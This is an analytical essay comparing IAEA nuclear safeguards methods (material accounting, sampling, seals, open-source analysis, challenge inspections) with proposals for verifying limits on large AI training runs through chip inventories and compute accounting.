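Nuclear inspectors try to give warning before a violation is complete. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert plutonium or uranium from civilian plants into bombs. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. These checks are similar to checking a declared inventory of AI chips. The agency also sets numerical goals for how much diverted material it should be able to detect, how soon, and with what probability.

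### How much, how soon, how surely

The agency's safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022), defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is more than the physical minimum because it allows for losses during manufacture. The glossary also gives a "conversion time" for each form of material, the time a state would need to turn it into metal bomb parts.

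| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure plutonium compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The times are deliberately pessimistic because they assume the state has already built and tested its conversion plants and the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The IAEA uses them to decide how quickly it must notice a diversion, so plutonium metal needs more frequent checks than spent fuel.

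For compute, the equivalent time depends on the number of chips, because a developer with ten times as many chips can finish a training run in about a tenth of the time. Having ten times as much plutonium does not get a state its first bomb ten times sooner. A cluster of 100 H100s would need 117 days to reach the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, which is slightly longer than the conversion time for spent fuel. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need 1.2 days, which is less than any time in the table.

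Detection probabilities vary with the task. When inspectors check a random sample of containers, the IAEA commonly aims for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of picking at least one falsified item. The chance of detecting the falsification can be lower, because the inspectors' measurements must also reveal it. For the statistical tests on a plant's accounts, the agency generally keeps the false-alarm probability small, for example 1%, because inspectors have to investigate every alarm.

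Governments have to decide whether a 50% chance of detection is enough, because physics cannot settle the question. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections. Daley expects similar arguments over how large an undeclared training run a verifier must be able to detect, how quickly and with what probability.

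### When the books and the scales disagree

To check a plant, the IAEA compares the material that should be there with the material that the operator measures. The difference is called "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (starting stock + additions − removals) − measured final stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships out 7,990 kg. Its books show 110 kg, but the operator finds only 60 kg. The MUF is 50 kg, more than six significant quantities.

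The apparent loss may be measurement error. Every weighing and chemical analysis has some error, and these combine into a standard error for the MUF, which the IAEA writes as σMUF. Its benchmark for plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel is 1%, set in the 1970s from operating experience. The benchmark is 0.5% for plants that make plutonium fuel and 0.2% for uranium enrichment. One per cent of 8,000 kg is 80 kg, so a MUF of 50 kg would be unremarkable.

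Eight tonnes a year is about the capacity planned for Japan's Rokkasho plant. At that size, a 1% standard error equals ten significant quantities. The table shows how the problem grows with plant size, assuming the same 1% standard error, a 1% false-alarm rate and one balance a year.

| Plutonium handled in a year | Standard error | Chance of noticing that 8 kg is missing | Loss with a 90% chance of detection |
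|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | 2 kg | 95% | 7 kg |
| 400 kg | 4 kg | 37% | 14 kg |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 9% | 29 kg |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 1.3% | 289 kg |

At the largest plant, stealing 8 kg of plutonium, enough for a bomb, raises the chance of an alarm only from 1% to 1.3%. The theft is hard to detect because 8 kg is a thousandth of the plant's throughput, while the measurements have a standard error of 1%. That standard error corresponds to an error factor of about 1.02, which is slightly better than Epoch AI's for CoreWeave, the most precise estimate of a chip stock so far.

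Balancing the material accounts every month makes a sudden theft easier to detect. If the relative error stayed at 1%, the standard error for each month would be about 6.7 kg, and the chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg would rise to 13%. But if a thief took the same 8 kg over a year, at two-thirds of a kilogram a month, the chance of at least one alarm during the year would be about 15%, compared with 11% if nothing were stolen. These figures assume that the monthly errors are independent, which would not be true if an instrument were badly calibrated.

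A state can exploit the uncertainty by truthfully reporting the lower final stock and blaming the gap on measurement error. It can make the gap look smaller by exaggerating how much material it threw away. Or it can keep the missing plutonium on its books and hope inspectors don't measure the emptied container.

Chips are easier to account for because inspectors can count them. The IAEA treats reactor fuel assemblies in the same way: when a site holds only separate, countable items, the MUF should be zero, and anything else needs an explanation. Inspectors do not have to check every item either. The agency's basic formula for the sample size is:

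n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of declared items, D is the number missing or false, and β is the acceptable chance of missing all of them. If a country declares a million chips and 10,000 are missing, a random sample of 231 gives inspectors a 90% chance of picking at least one missing chip, and a sample of 70 gives them a 50% chance. To detect the same loss reliably from an outside estimate of the total, they would need the estimate to be accurate to half a per cent.

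Scher and Thiergart propose this kind of random check at declared data centres. It works only if inspectors can choose from every site and the owner cannot move chips ahead of them. Nuclear inspectors call the same trick with nuclear material "borrowing", and sometimes visit several plants at once to prevent it. Random sampling also cannot detect chips that the owner never registered.

### Seals and cameras

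Measurements cannot rule out the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium from a large plant, so the IAEA also watches for anyone removing it. Inspectors put seals on containers and equipment, and cameras record what happens between visits, a practice called containment and surveillance. Whether a seal is intact is just as clear at a plant that handles 8 tonnes as at one that handles 200 kg.

Seals can also save inspectors from measuring material again. Some reactors run for 18 months between refuellings, so inspectors cannot examine the fuel in the core every year. If the core has stayed under seal since the last check, the IAEA can rely on the earlier record until the operator next opens the core. At plants with large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the IAEA's agreements allow continuous inspection, in which the agency follows key operations as they happen.

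Cameras and seals cannot measure how much material has left. They also cover only the places where inspectors have installed them, so inspectors would need another way to detect a secret plant. For chips, a camera at the loading bay could show that somebody had removed servers, but not what the remaining servers were computing.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring at eight or nine times the rate of states that inspect each other, and argue that an AI agreement should make continuous monitoring its main layer. Their proposed network would collect power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns and voluntary reports from equipment. Governments or companies would have to cooperate for most of this data to be collected.

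### From a news report to an inspection

Open sources help the IAEA look for activities a state has not declared. The agency collects government publications, company announcements, scientific papers, trade records, satellite images and news, but most of the information it uses comes from states' reports and its own inspections.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency handles open-source material. Software searches the web for keywords related to nuclear technology and adds new items to a database twice a day. It tags each item by country, facility and stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, and an AI system predicts the item's relevance. Analysts then discard irrelevant items and correct the tags. Each analyst covers certain countries and may spend from five minutes to an hour a day on this work. In the agency's annual reviews of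 national nuclear programmes, analysts compare the results with declarations and inspection findings.

When a news report or satellite image contradicts a declaration, the IAEA can ask the state for an explanation. Some countries have accepted an "additional protocol", an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. In those countries, the agency can also visit a location to resolve the inconsistency, and it relies on what the inspectors find rather than on the report or image that prompted the visit. It normally gives at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already at the site for another visit. The inspectors can look around, examine records and wipe surfaces with a clean cloth. Laboratories can then analyse microscopic particles on the cloth to find out what kinds of nuclear material people have handled there.

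The best-known example is Natanz in Iran, where an exiled opposition group announced in August 2002 that the country was building a secret nuclear facility. The IAEA asked Iran about it the following month, and its director general visited in February 2003 and saw a uranium enrichment plant under construction. How the group got its information is disputed, so the case is weak evidence that outside analysts can find a secret site unaided, but it does show a public claim leading to questions and then a visit. The visit came six months after the announcement, long enough for a cluster of only 100 H100s to complete a run that MIRI's draft would forbid.

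AI inspectors would also lack anything like the particles on the cloth. If someone removed the chips from a room, the cabling and cooling pipes left behind might show that it had held computers, but probably not what those computers had done.

### Where the AI proposals put open sources

Several proposals for verifying AI agreements would similarly use open sources to support stronger checks. The table compares three of them.

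| Proposal | Main checks | Role of open sources | How it describes effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Ten methods, from satellite images to reporting by the chips themselves | Help detect large sites and unusual imports | Lists ways to evade each national method, without detection probabilities |
| Scher and Thiergart | Tracking chips from the factory and checking how owners use them | Rough estimates of existing stocks and some help in finding sites | Rates feasibility and aims to make violations far more costly |
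| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Six layers, three technical and three based on people | "Less robust" supplements outside the six layers | Compares the layers' strengths and weaknesses in words |

Wasil and colleagues give open sources the largest role. Five of their ten methods are national technical means, which need no permission from the suspected country. Outside analysts can do some of this work with commercial satellite images and published trade figures. Three methods are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, and two depend on changes to the chips. A country that cheats could use older or domestically made chips to avoid customs records, shell companies to disguise payments, and a small team to reduce the risk of a whistleblower. Wasil and colleagues therefore want to combine methods with different weaknesses.

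Scher and Thiergart expect less from searching for buildings. They think it may work if the agreement only covers sites with more than about 50,000 chips, five times the smallest size that *How to Catch a GPU* says satellites can reliably detect. A site with 50,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than six hours. They define their goal by how much harder verification makes a forbidden run, instead of by the probability of detecting it. For example, verification should make the run take more than 100 times as long, which would delay a cluster that could otherwise finish in 1.2 days by about four months.

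The six layers in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* are security features inside chips, devices that read the network traffic between chips, sensors that measure properties such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Open sources might still reveal a violation through the economic, scientific or military effects of a forbidden model. But these effects may appear too late to prevent harm, particularly if the developer only uses the model internally.

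Each layer is supposed to provide largely independent evidence. If all six worked and each had an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation, at least one would detect it 98% of the time. But the technical layers still need substantial research, and the three that rely on people are likely to miss the same violations. An employee too loyal or too frightened to contact a whistleblower programme may also lie in an interview and refuse to help a foreign intelligence service.

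Nobody seems to have published a detection probability for open sources in any of these roles. Without one, negotiators cannot tell whether adding open sources to an inspection system would raise its chance of detecting a hidden site by one percentage point or thirty.

Krawec recommends building a public AI counterpart to the IAEA's database. Independent researchers could start it without permission from a government or developer, and she considers it highly feasible in the short term. It could collect model announcements, research papers, patents and shipping records for computer hardware. She rates compulsory hardware inventories as much less feasible, because they need an authority that can demand them.

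The database would be much more useful with those inventories. A satellite image of an unknown building matters to the IAEA because analysts can compare it with what the state has declared. If nobody has to declare data centres, analysts have no declaration to compare with a picture of an unlisted one, and its owner has no duty to answer questions about it.

### A rough screen followed by a visit

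Inspectors can use a method to decide where to go even if it is too inaccurate to support an accusation. Suppose a country has 300 buildings with large, unexplained power use, and three of them contain hidden AI clusters. Analysts screen all 300 using satellite images, permits and news reports, and inspectors visit every building the analysts flag. Assume that a visit has a 95% chance of confirming a hidden cluster where there is one, and a 1% chance of wrongly identifying one where there isn't.

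The analysts can choose how readily to flag a building. The table shows four settings for the same screening method.

| Innocent buildings flagged | Hidden sites flagged | Expected visits | Hidden sites flagged and confirmed | Expected number of innocent owners accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 4 | 24% | 0.03 |
| 5% | 50% | 16 | 48% | 0.15 |
| 20% | 79% | 62 | 75% | 0.6 |
| 50% | 95% | 151 | 90% | 1.5 |

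At the 20% setting, about one flagged building in 26 contains a hidden cluster, so an accusation based on the screen alone would almost certainly be wrong. After inspectors visited the flagged buildings, about four accusations in five would be correct. They would find three-quarters of the hidden clusters in 62 visits. Visiting all 300 buildings would find 95%, but would take nearly five times as many visits and lead to about three false accusations.

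The verifier should therefore set a lower alarm line for a screen than for an accusation. A false alarm from the screen leads to one unnecessary visit, but a hidden site that the screen misses is never visited. The best setting depends on how many visits the agreement allows. MIRI's draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year, which would cover the 16 visits at the 5% setting and find about half of the hidden sites. At that rate, the 62 visits at the 20% setting would take more than three years.

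Inspectors could spread the visits over several years and cross off buildings as they cleared them. But an owner who knew which buildings had been cleared could move chips into one, so inspectors would have to revisit some at random.

### When the owner refuses

The second stage works only if inspectors can get in. An owner with a hidden cluster has good reason to refuse, and if refusal has no consequences, the share of hidden sites that inspectors confirm falls to zero at every setting in the table. The verifier then has only the result of the screen, and at the 20% setting, a flagged site has a one-in-26 chance of being a hidden cluster.

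One remedy is to count refusal against the party that refuses. The IAEA lists denial of access as a possible anomaly when it has a legal right to enter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an AI agreement could presume that a party refusing to cooperate has broken the rules, or could make the refusal itself a violation.

A refusal is stronger evidence of a hidden site when innocent owners rarely refuse. At the 20% setting, the screen flags about 59 innocent buildings and two or three hidden sites. If every guilty owner refuses and only 2% of innocent owners do, about two-thirds of refusals come from guilty owners. If 20% of innocent owners refuse, that share falls to one-sixth.

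Innocent owners may have good reasons to refuse inspection. Daley points out that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Inspectors checking a training limit could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support its armed forces. Daley describes a vicious circle in which a government restricts access because it fears spying, and its rival grows doubtful and demands more access.

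Nuclear inspectors deal with this through "managed access". A state can ask for arrangements that protect commercial or sensitive information, as long as inspectors can still do the work needed to answer their question. If the state cannot provide the required access, it should make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means, such as a visit to an adjacent location. Daley wants AI monitoring to go further, so that the inspected country can verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. He thinks it is still conjecture whether this could work against a state trying to learn more than it should.

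A right of access also needs political support, since MIRI's draft would let the United States or China veto an inspection on its own territory. Even the automatic trigger that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose could not force a powerful government to let inspectors in.

### What a chip count leaves out

Even a perfect inventory would not show what a country had done with its chips. When a state puts plutonium into a bomb, the plutonium is missing from the store. Declared chips used for a forbidden training run stay in their racks, so inspectors checking their sample of 231 would find nothing wrong.

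Scher and Thiergart therefore treat finding the chips and checking their use as separate goals. Checking use requires accounting for chip-hours, with a very small margin for error. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours. A million H100s provide almost 8.8 billion chip-hours a year, so the run would use less than one hour in 12,000. Even if inspectors could account for 99.9% of the hours, the rest would be enough for twelve forbidden runs.

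This somewhat overstates the danger, because a developer cannot easily combine a few idle minutes on chips scattered across hundreds of sites. A large training run normally needs many connected chips working together for hours or days, so inspectors could concentrate on long periods of unexplained activity in large clusters. They could also rerun a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results match.

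Scher and Thiergart also suggest physically limiting the connections between chips, for example by giving groups of 128 chips fast connections within each group but very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little data, but they could not efficiently exchange the much larger amounts needed to train a model across many groups. A single group of 128 H100s would need more than seven months to reach 10^24 FLOP at 40% of peak speed. Inspectors would have to check the cables and the equipment that limits the connections, but would not need to see any code.

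The six layers in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* include checks on how chips are used as well as where they are, but they are meant for activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months. Three thousand H100s running for three months at 40% of peak speed would perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, nine times the limit in MIRI's draft. A developer could therefore exceed that limit with a run too short for the layers to cover.
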